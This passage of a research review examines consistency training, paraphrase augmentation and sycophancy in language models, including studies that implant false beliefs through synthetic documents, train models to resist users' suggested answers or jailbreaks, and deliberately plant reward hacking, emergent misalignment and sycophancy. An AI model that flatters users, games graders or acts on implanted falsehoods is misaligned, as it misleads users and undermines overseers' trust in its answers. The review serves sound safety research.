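Part of the fall in the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording follows from greater consistency and need not mean lost knowledge. If a model always answered every version of a question alike, that share would equal both the share right in every wording and the average accuracy across wordings. The two shares must therefore move toward each other as a model becomes steadier. With DeepSeek's rewordings, the share right in every wording rose from 5.7 to 18.3 percent after training, while the share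 right in at least one fell from 42.0 to 36.0 percent. Average accuracy rose from 21.6 to 26.3 percent, so more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But on at least 6 percent of the questions, the model went from being right in some wordings to being wrong in all of them. Yu and colleagues don't report whether it then gave the same wrong answer each time, so some of these errors may be stable and others may vary with the wording.

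### New wordings and new facts

The gains carry over to rewriters that were not used in training. On SimpleQuestions, they were slightly larger with DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-32B than with the rewriter that supplied the training data, so it is unlikely that Qwen3-8B had only adapted to one rewriter's style. However, all four rewriters produce similar rewordings, since each is a language model rephrasing a single question.

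Other experiments suggest that training on one wording, or even several, may not carry over to wordings that differ more. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a way to write facts about a user directly into a small part of a model's parameters. In a test of four facts with five new wordings each, the model answered half of the new wordings correctly when each fact was stored under one phrase. Most of these successes ended in the same words as the stored phrase. Storing each fact under all five new wordings as well raised the result to 100 percent, but this no longer tested the model on wordings it hadn't been given. The test was tiny and the method is unusual. *Hubble* (2025), which inserted chosen texts into the training of larger models, reports a more severe failure. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, did no better than chance on the original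 questions. Reworded biographies worked better in the same project, and the researchers could still extract personal details that the models had learned from them.

The gain on new facts, measured on PopQA, is smaller but consistent, between 3.3 and 4.5 points on the strictest measure. This result is more revealing because, apart from any overlap between the two datasets, training never supplied the answers to these questions. It can only have made the model settle more firmly on answers it already tended to give, and average accuracy across wordings rose by no more than 2.7 points. Untrained facts have no label that can correct a model's mistaken tendency, as trained facts do, and the share of PopQA questions that the model got wrong in every wording rose by between 1.3 and 2.1 points.

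It is less clear how much of this comes from the rewordings, because Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the model before fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of rewording, they would have needed a second model, trained just as long on the same questions in their original wording.

### What rewording changes inside a model

An older set of experiments includes that comparison and also shows where a model stores the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of all the people, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half.

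When each person had one biography of six sentences in a fixed order, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better. Five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, raised accuracy to 96.6 percent. Accuracy was 41 percent with different wording but no shuffling, and 70 percent with five shuffled copies of the same six sentences, so varying the order mattered at least as much as varying the wording.

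To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only 2 percent of the time until just before the text named the company. The model had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta" instead of connecting the employer with the person. When it had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly every detail as soon as the person's name had appeared.

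This matters because judging whether a belief is safe means holding fixed the way it was formed. A model that gets from a birth date to an employer gives the right answer only when the right sentences happen to come first. Varying the biographies steadied the output and also gave the model a different, more dependable route to the answer. When only some of the people had varied biographies, accuracy also improved for those with a single biography. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the invented biographies, likewise treats varied text as essential for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorize.

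None of this shows that fine-tuning on reworded questions has the same effect. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text from which their models first learned the facts, and they warn that varying it during fine-tuning is often too late. Choi reports only the answers of the fine-tuned models. Yu and colleagues examined internal states only in Qwen2.5-3B, which they had not fine-tuned to answer reworded questions. The gains on PopQA, where training added no facts, fit better with a change in how Qwen3-8B processes questions or selects among answers than in how it stores each fact.

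Later work also makes rewording look less effective than the jump from 9.7 to 96.6 percent did. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, further trained existing models on 36 new scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They kept the total amount of relevant text fixed and compared repeated originals, reworded versions, and what they call auxiliary views, which explain the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. Rewording helped when the models trained on small batches of text, but the benefit shrank as batches grew. At a batch size of 1,024, accuracy on factual questions was 37.2 percent with repetition and 37.5 percent with rewordings. It reached 40.3 percent with both rewordings and auxiliary views, and 42.3 percent with auxiliary views alone.

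This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about rewording. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96, while Chang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that rewording made factual learning worse, used batches of 2,048. Lee and colleagues think that large batches mix in enough other text to prevent overfitting on their own, so rewording adds little. They also found that rewording changed the model's parameters more than repetition did, and more than a mixture of rewordings and auxiliary views. They interpret much of this change as the model absorbing differences in phrasing. Rewording slightly harmed their smallest model, which had one billion parameters, but it greatly helped Allen-Zhu and Li's even smaller models. Those models were trained from scratch only on biographies, which may be a different problem.

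A model can also store a fact in a form that works only for direct questions. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on new biomedical facts and then asked questions that required combining two of them. Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6 percent of the facts but answered only 12.4 percent of the combined questions. The model often contained the information it needed, since copying its internal state for the relevant name from one layer to another raised accuracy to 50.4 percent, while copying the state for an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4 percent. The researchers chose the layers after seeing which worked best, so 50.4 percent is an upper limit. Rewording the direct questions would not have exposed this gap.

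### Rewording a falsehood

Paraphrase augmentation makes a model's answer stable by training it on the same label in many contexts. This works whether or not the label is true, so the answer's accuracy depends on the label. The contexts need not be proper rewordings. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) replace random words in the training text, leave the words the model must predict unchanged, and report that this reduces the need for rewordings.

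If that division is right, varied training on a false claim should produce a stable error, and it does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, for each of 24 false claims. One set treated 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, when the usual figure is 350°F. After fine-tuning on such documents, Llama 3.3 70B repeated most of the false claims and used them in other tasks, such as writing code for an oven. It generally kept asserting them when a prompt stated that it had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued against it for four turns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested models that had learned to accept whatever facts their prompt contained, and found that they abandoned those facts under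 such arguments more readily than models trained on documents about one particular claim.

Slocum and colleagues also tried replacing the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of the false claim. The paraphrases worked about as well on direct questions, but the varied documents were much better at getting the model to use the claim in tasks that never mention it. This matches what Lee and colleagues found for true material, and it suggests that rewording alone is enough to establish an answer, true or false, without connecting it to much else the model has learned.

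A model's existing knowledge partly protects it against false labels. Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. For example, a model trained to say that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Training worked better when the original model had given the false claim a higher probability. Well-known truths are therefore harder to overwrite than obscure ones, and people are presumably least likely to notice a wrong answer in the training data when it concerns an obscure fact.

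## Training models to ignore a user's suggested answer

When researchers train a model on labeled answers, its stable answers are only as accurate as the labels. They can also train for stability without labels, by using the model's own answer under good conditions as the target. They have done this mostly to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong.

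Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, illustrate the problem with simple arithmetic. Given the clean prompt "What is 2 + 2?" with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4, the model picks B. In the wrapped prompt, the user first says that they like answer A, and a sycophantic model may now pick A. A right answer that the model abandons so easily looks lucky, like one that depends on how the question is worded. But a user who names an option might know something, whereas rewording a question gives the model no evidence about which answer is right.

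### Copying the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's own answer to the clean prompt, including any reasoning it writes out, becomes the training target for the wrapped prompt. If $\hat{y}$ is that answer and $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before training, the loss for one question is

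$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid q_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid q_{\text{clean}}).$$

This is the loss for paraphrase augmentation with the model's own answer $\hat{y}$ in place of the known answer $a$.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it than when nobody did. Training reduced this difference from 23 to 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers to questions without suggestions reduced it to 16 points, so pairing the prompts accounts for most of the effect. For eight other kinds of misleading cue that were absent from training, such as a wrongly labeled example, the average difference fell from 43 to 27 points.

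The training did not make the model's answers more consistent when questions were reworded. Chua and colleagues asked the model 600 questions in ten wordings each and calculated the entropy of its answers, a measure of how much they vary. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after. A model can therefore learn to keep its answer when a user suggests another, yet still change it when someone rephrases the question.

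Chua and colleagues mainly wanted a model's written reasoning to reflect what drives its answers, and they argue that this requires consistency but not correctness.

### Matching internal states

Irpan and colleagues added activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the model's internal state. As a language model reads a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer of the model updates that list. The method trains the model to produce the same numbers on the wrapped prompt as the original model did on the clean one:

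$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\,\big\|\,h_{\theta,t,l}(q_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(q_{\text{clean}})\,\big\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}(q)$ is the state at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\mathbb{E}_{t,l}$ is an average over layers and over the tokens in the ending that both prompts share. In the example, the user's remark comes before the sum and its two options, so the sum and options are the shared ending. Training became unstable when the researchers tried to match the states at every position.

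This loss doesn't include any answers, not even the model's own, but if the model reaches the same state as it does without the user's suggestion, it should also give the same answer.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching internal states could work. While Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, read a wrapped prompt, they replaced its internal states with those from the clean prompt, a method they call activation patching. The patched model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without patching. Patching a single layer raised the rate to only 65 percent.

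Patching's score of 86 percent is close to what a model would get if it ignored the user completely. Such a model would still sometimes pick the suggested wrong option by mistake. Gemma 2 2B answers 61 percent of clean questions correctly on MMLU, the four-option exam used in this test. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick any particular one 13 percent of the time, so ignoring the user would give it a score of about 87 percent.

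### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Training had a smaller effect than patching. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong option the user suggested and how accurate it was on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
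| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods improved every Gemma model by about 10 to 15 points. This closed between a third and just over half of the gap to the score each model would get if the user's suggestion had no effect on its answers. On Gemini, BCT gained 3 points. ACT's gain was within the margin of error, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 2.5 points, which was outside the margin. ACT also made Gemma 2 2B less accurate. These losses fit poorly with the paper's remark that ACT tended to have milder side effects on MMLU.

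Irpan and colleagues don't report how often the models gave the correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one. A model that switches from the right answer to a wrong one the user didn't suggest still counts as having avoided sycophancy, so the scores can't show how many answers became safe.

The results depend heavily on which answers the model is trained to give. The researchers also trained each model on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than Gemini. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent, and it accepted wrong suggestions more often than before.

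### When the clean answer is wrong

Irpan and colleagues write that consistency training makes a model's existing good behavior more robust but does not teach it new good behavior, and that the method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In their work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, they kept only the examples where the model did so. They describe no such filter for factual questions, and they list as one difference from their method that an earlier one by Wei and colleagues did not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

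Ignoring the user has different effects depending on who is right. If the clean answer is right and the user is wrong, it protects a right answer. If both are wrong, the model keeps its own error instead of adopting the user's. If the clean answer is wrong and the user is right, the model misses a correction, and its error becomes a stable one. (A separate problem arises when a model is already sycophantic before training, in which case the same methods can make it worse, as Africa and Mani found.)

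How much this costs depends on how good users' suggestions are. Suppose that a question has $K$ options, that the user names the right one with probability $r$, and that the user picks at random among the others when wrong. If the user names option $X$, Bayes' rule says how the odds between $X$ and another option $Y$ should change:

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{user names } X)}{P(Y \mid \text{user names } X)} = \frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} \times \frac{r\,(K-1)}{1-r}$$

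The last fraction measures how strong the suggestion is as evidence. With four options, a user who guesses is right a quarter of the time, so the fraction is 1, the odds stay the same, and the suggestion is irrelevant. If the user is right 80 percent of the time, the fraction is 12. In that case, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the user's option 0.05 should still keep its answer, but it should switch if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2.

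Chua and colleagues had the user suggest a random option, which was sometimes right, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the suggestion, not opposed to it. Ignoring the user was therefore the correct policy in their training data. Irpan and colleagues always had the user prefer a wrong option, in both training and testing. A model could do well on this data by learning to avoid whatever option the user prefers, which would be a mistake with any user who does better than chance.

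Models already seem to defer more where they have more reason to. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models give in to users more often on questions they had originally answered wrongly. A model following the formula would do roughly the same, since it is presumably less confident in its wrong answers. Much of the deference that training removes was therefore on questions the model had originally got wrong.

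Accepting a suggestion doesn't necessarily make an answer unsafe. In Pritchard's example, a newspaper reader knows the lottery result by relying on a source that could not easily have been wrong. A model's answer could be safe in the same way if the model relies on a careful user, but not if it happens to accept a lucky guess.

### What happens to correct suggestions

Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues tested their models only with wrong suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested correct ones. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions using BCT, ACT and two other methods. One, from Gautam, Shah and colleagues in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches which parts of the prompt the model attends to. The other, from Imran, Gupta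 and colleagues in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it.

Many of the training targets were wrong, since only 45 percent of Gemma's clean answers and 53 percent of Llama's were correct. The user suggested the right option in 239 of the training questions. In 144 of those, Gemma's clean answer was different, so BCT trained Gemma to reject the correct suggestion in favor of its own wrong answer.

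All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less. BCT, for example, cut the rate at which Gemma abandoned a right answer for the suggested wrong one from 49 percent to 12 percent. To test whether the models also followed correct suggestions less, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly by itself and suggested either the right option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half of the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the two drops were nearly equal. Depending on the method, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues also cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who found that after similar training, two much larger models agreed less with users who were right.

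Ignoring the suggestions isn't obviously a fault. They came with no supporting reasons, and in training only one in five was right, which is no better than guessing among four options. A model that learned to ignore them had learned something true about its training data. The harm would come later, if the model also ignored users whose suggestions were more reliable.

A natural remedy is to choose better targets, and Gupta and colleagues tried two. One used the formula above, with $r$ set to 0.8 in the main test, to shift the target toward the user's option. The other used the known answers to keep the model's clean answer when it was right, replace it with the correct answer when only the user was right, and drop the question when both were wrong. Neither made the models selective, since they followed both correct and wrong suggestions more often than after ordinary BCT. A possible reason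 is that nothing in the prompt distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. The model could have told them apart only by knowing the subject, and it lacked that knowledge on the questions where it needed the user's help.

The training also left in place much of the process by which suggestions influence answers. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few components that carry this influence. When they reset these components in the trained models to their clean-prompt values, 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors caused by suggestions disappeared, while resetting random components corrected at most 12 percent. So the methods seem mostly to weaken the influence of suggestions, without giving the model a new way to judge them. Gautam and colleagues had found that BCT changes a model in a different direction from the methods that match internal states, but the outcome was much the same when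 the suggestion was correct.

Even the resistance to wrong suggestions was narrow, because it depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow it, and BCT made Llama slightly more likely to follow it than before training. ACT's result follows from its loss, which covers only the tokens after the suggestion. Mixing the positions during training helped BCT when the suggestion came at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the beginning.

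### Suggestions with something behind them

A fairer test of whether this training makes models ignore evidence would use sources they have reason to trust. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is an excess of a useful ability, revising answers in light of new information. In their view, a model should revise its answer if the evidence it has at the time supports the change, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true.

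Four leading models answered exam questions that came with a claim that a wrong option was correct. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a more accurate source. They also moved toward a user's false claim about as much when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, which suggests that they were not mainly trying to please the user.

Shapira and colleagues then compared deference to users with deference to credible sources, such as experts and textbooks. In half of the questions, the suggested answer was correct and the model's own was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. But Opus adopted a credible source's answer only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. The two models may already differ in how readily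 they change their answers. But within a single model, instructions to resist the user also reduced deference to credible sources.

In two smaller models, the researchers traced part of the cause to 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that they had selected only for their role in sycophancy. When they set these parameters to zero, the models gave in to users less but also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. The models' scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

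In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Like the interventions above, this was not consistency training. They then showed the models real evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage, on questions the models had answered wrongly. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to bare objections 33 points less often after training, but it also corrected itself 54 points less often when shown evidence. The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, the models made correct revisions less often under at least one of the two ways of presenting the evidence.

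This training used known answers, so the missing labels in BCT can't fully explain the loss. The loss also isn't inevitable. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, the same Llama model gave in 42 points less often and corrected itself 10 points more often. Training for both goals at once improved both on three of the four datasets for that model, but on only one of four for Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in before training.

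Reinforcement learning may do better, because it can reward correct answers directly. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with cues that were right half the time. The model became more accurate when the cues were wrong and did no worse when they were right. With more than two options, a cue that is right half the time is more accurate than a random guess, so training still gave this model some incentive to use the cues. But this kind of reward requires someone to know the correct answers, which BCT was meant to make unnecessary.

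## Consistency training on models with planted faults

Training on clean answers relies on the model behaving well until someone adds a misleading cue. Africa and Mani, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the model already has a fault. They gave open models a bad habit, applied consistency training, and measured the habit again. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they argue that such training removes some faults and strengthens others.

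### Planting a fault and measuring it twice

In each experiment, the researchers first plant a fault by fine-tuning a model on bad examples. The faulty model then answers new prompts (500 in the paper's worked example), and a consistency method turns its answers into pseudo-labels. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the faulty model on those pseudo-labels and check whether the fault has become more or less common. The two clean-prompt methods, BCT and ACT, train on pairs of prompts instead.

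Africa and Mani planted four faults. One was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by picking the most lenient grader. Another was emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that follows from narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice. For a third, a spurious correlation, they used restaurant reviews in which every mention of "ambiance" came with a positive rating, so the model learned to treat the word as praise.

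The fourth fault, sycophancy, can be shown with the earlier example of the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division. Dividing 56 by 21 leaves 14, dividing 21 by 14 leaves 7, and dividing 14 by 7 leaves nothing, so the answer is 7. The task comes from *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues. In their training data, some users ask for the divisor and others propose one, which is always correct and which the model confirms. No example shows the model agreeing with a mistake, but it learns to confirm wrong proposals too. If a user stops after the first division and proposes 14, the model confirms it. Africa and Mani produced this fault with about 20 examples, and their models then agreed with 78 percent of wrong proposals on average.

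Azarbal and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only if the model gives the right answer when asked directly. Africa and Mani count every wrong proposal that the model accepts, so their rate also includes cases where the model accepts the user's number because it can't work out the divisor itself.

They planted each fault five times in each of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and once in each of two models with 70 billion. That makes 27 faulty models per fault and 108 in all. Besides BCT and ACT, they tried five ways of producing pseudo-labels:

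- Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three sampled answers.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different procedures and lets a separate model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches the one the model gives in another format.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5 and trains it on the answer with the grade attached.

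The paper reports 602 runs, though its tables add up to 682, apparently because the smaller figure leaves out half of the BCT and ACT runs.

### Two faults usually fell and one usually rose

The table shows how common each fault was before consistency training, how many runs reduced it, and the average change in percentage points. The averages leave out the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Rate before | Runs that reduced it | Five pseudo-label methods | BCT | ACT |
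|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Only 25 percent of the sycophancy runs reduced the fault. Africa and Mani calculate that a share this low had less than a one in ten billion probability of arising by chance. That figure overstates the evidence because their test treats the 174 runs as independent, although they come from only 27 faulty models. The test also counts a run that changed nothing as a failure to reduce the fault, and a model that already agreed with every wrong proposal could not get worse.

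The average rise also depends heavily on one model. With the five pseudo-label methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is trained only to continue text. It fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to act as an assistant. Africa and Mani conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback, part of that further training, protects a model from this effect. But if the five smaller models count about equally toward the average of 4.2, sycophancy in the other three rose by an average of only about half a point. Two of those, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear to be base models. The contrast may therefore reflect one version of Llama more than base models in general, unless the other base models were already too sycophantic to rise much.

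BCT and ACT produced the largest changes, but they may have damaged the models. After training, their average scores on MMLU, the four-option exam, were 26 and 28 percent, where guessing gives 25. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52 percent. The paper's breakdown by model contradicts these averages, so they suggest damage but don't establish it. Such damage could explain some of the changes, since a model that has lost most of its abilities will also be bad at cheating on tests. On the divisor task, the judge had to label every reply, even a muddled one, as either agreement or correction.

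Reward hacking usually fell in the smaller models, but at 70 billion parameters it rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs at that size. Africa and Mani rightly call these results exploratory, since each set of ten runs starts from just two faulty models.

### Brittle and coherent faults

To explain the pattern, Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which come and go as the prompt or the sampling changes, and entrenches coherent faults, which persist across those changes. Suppose a model almost always accepts a user's wrong proposal that the divisor is 14, however the user phrases it. Nearly all the pseudo-labels will then contain the same kind of error, and training on them can only strengthen the habit. If a model instead cheats in a different way each time, and sometimes not at all, the training has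 no single form of cheating to reinforce.

Their evidence that the faults differ in this way is indirect. They had an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama produce labels for the same prompts and measured the symmetric KL divergence between the two sets of labels. The divergence was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. They also read the outputs and found that sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

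But this compares two models, while the hypothesis is about how one model behaves when the prompt or sampling changes. Two models could disagree even if each was perfectly consistent. The tasks could also account for much of the gap, since there are few ways to confirm a divisor and many ways to write a function or answer a quiz. A direct test would be to reword each prompt, count how often the same faulty model repeats its fault, and check whether that count predicts how training affects the fault.

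Without such a test, it is too easy to call a fault brittle just because training reduced it. The paper introduces emergent misalignment as "coherent, broad misbehavior", but groups it with the brittle faults once training has reduced it. When reward hacking rose in the largest models, Africa and Mani suggested that larger models cheat more coherently. That may be true, but they did not measure coherence beforehand.

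### Does choosing among answers cause the change?

Africa and Mani also prove when choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. If a method samples $k$ answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, $S_{(k)}$, then

$$P(\text{chosen answer is faulty}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(S_{(k)})\right].$$

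The best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, because all $k$ must fall below a threshold for the best to do so:

$$P(S_{(k)} \le t) = P(S \le t)^k.$$

If faulty answers become more common as the score rises, selection increases the fault, and selecting from more candidates increases it further. If they become less common, selection reduces the fault. If their frequency doesn't change with the score, selection has no effect on the fault.

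For example, suppose a model accepts 14 in 60 percent of its samples and corrects the user in the rest. A method that samples three answers and always scores acceptance higher will choose a correction only if all three samples are corrections, so the share of labels that accept 14 rises to $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94 percent. If corrections always score higher, the share falls to $0.6^3$, or about 22 percent. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the share stays at 60 percent.

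In most of the cases measured, the rate of the fault varied by less than 10 points between the lowest- and highest-scoring answers. The highest-scoring of three answers lies on average three quarters of the way up the ranking, compared with halfway for an answer picked at random. If the fault rate changed steadily by 10 points across the ranking, choosing the best of three would therefore shift the share of faulty labels by about 2.5 points. That is far too little to explain why diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 27.7 points, but it isn't negligible beside the 4.2 points that self-confidence added to sycophancy.

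The clearest exception was reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, where higher-scoring answers were less often faulty. The paper links this relationship to the rise in reward hacking at 70 billion parameters, but its own proposition predicts a fall when higher-scoring answers are less often faulty. Reward hacking did fall in the 8-billion-parameter model, by 14.9 points on average.

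Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 on one model with the reward-hacking fault. A single candidate worked about as well as any larger number, even though it leaves nothing to select. However, this evidence is limited because the counts behind it are probably small. Nearly all the changes they list are multiples of 1/41, and the starting rate of 22.78 percent equals 41/180, so the listed changes are probably relative to the starting rate. If so, the best result with one candidate, a reduction of 22 percent, means 32 faulty answers out of 180 instead of 41. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

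### Training without selection

A better control is greedy self-training, in which the model answers each prompt once, taking the most probable word at every step, and then trains on that answer with no scoring or filtering. In 20 runs per fault, this reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8 on average, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from training on the model's own answers. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas four of the five pseudo-label methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points.

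Africa and Mani's inference that scoring and selection drive the rise in sycophancy is hard to reconcile with how the methods work. Self-refinement and self-rewarding raised sycophancy the most, by 7.8 and 6.0 points, but neither chose among competing answers in the main experiments. Sycophancy fell slightly with diverse decoding, which does choose among answers. Some methods also sample with more randomness than greedy self-training, and Africa and Mani acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of this difference from the effect of selection.

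Multi-view consistency also takes the most probable word at each step, but it discards answers that don't match the model's answer in either of two other formats. The two procedures differ mainly in this filter, which makes the comparison cleaner. On the same faulty models, sycophancy was 7.2 points higher with the filter than without it. This fits the hypothesis if agreement with the user survives a change of format more often than correction does. However, the p-value is 0.042 and this is one of many such comparisons, so the result may well be due to chance. The filter also leaves the model with fewer examples to train on.

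Africa and Mani favor a shift in the distribution of answers as the explanation for most of their results. If pseudo-labels matched the model's own mix of answers exactly, training on them would on average leave the model unchanged. Always taking the most probable answer, asking for a revision or attaching a grade changes the mix, and training moves the model toward the new mix. They define a measure of this shift but report no values for it, and they say that a complete causal account remains open.

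Sycophancy rose even when an independently trained reward model, rather than the model itself, chose the pseudo-labels. The average rise was just 1.5 points, but sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Developers often use reward models to select training data, so the finding may matter beyond methods called consistency training.

### Why earlier experiments found the opposite

Irpan and colleagues used BCT and ACT to make models less sycophantic, but in Africa and Mani's experiments both methods made models more sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave good answers to clean prompts, so training spread that behavior to the wrapped prompts. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic from the start, and by their account the answers to clean prompts often contained the fault already.

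*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, which Africa also worked on, provides some support. It describes models that learned to behave harmfully under a particular instruction, such as being told that they write insecure code, but behaved well without it. The researchers treated the instruction as the wrapper and used BCT to train each model toward the good answers it gave without the instruction. Harmful replies fell to nearly zero in all three models tested, and also became rarer when the instruction was reworded. So BCT can remove a planted fault, provided the clean answers are free of it.

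The reconciliation fits the divisor task less well. The clean prompt contains no proposal to agree with, so the answer can't be sycophantic in the usual sense. If the model answers 7, BCT should teach it to say 7 when the user proposes 14, which would make it less sycophantic. The reconciliation therefore holds only if the planted fault spoiled the clean answers in some other way, perhaps by making the model worse at arithmetic or making it tend to confirm things that nobody has proposed. Africa and Mani measured accuracy on direct questions but don't include it in their results.

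ACT matches internal states only over the ending that both prompts share. The two divisor prompts share almost no ending, because one ends with the numbers and the other with "Is this right?" The 18.8-point rise may therefore come from ACT being poorly suited to this task, or from general damage to the models, rather than from entrenchment.

### From planted faults to false answers

Of the four faults, sycophancy on the divisor task is the closest to an ordinary factual error, because a model that accepts 14 is asserting something false. The proposition about selection also applies to false answers, since its proof works for any property that an answer either has or lacks. Choosing the highest-scoring answers therefore favors true ones only if true answers tend to score higher. A model's confidence may track truth on factual questions better than it tracked these faults, in which case selection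 would help.

When an error is completely stable, no method of choosing among the model's own answers can produce a correct pseudo-label. The base Llama model accepted more of the wrong proposals after training than before, which suggests that a general tendency to err can also spread to cases the model used to get right.

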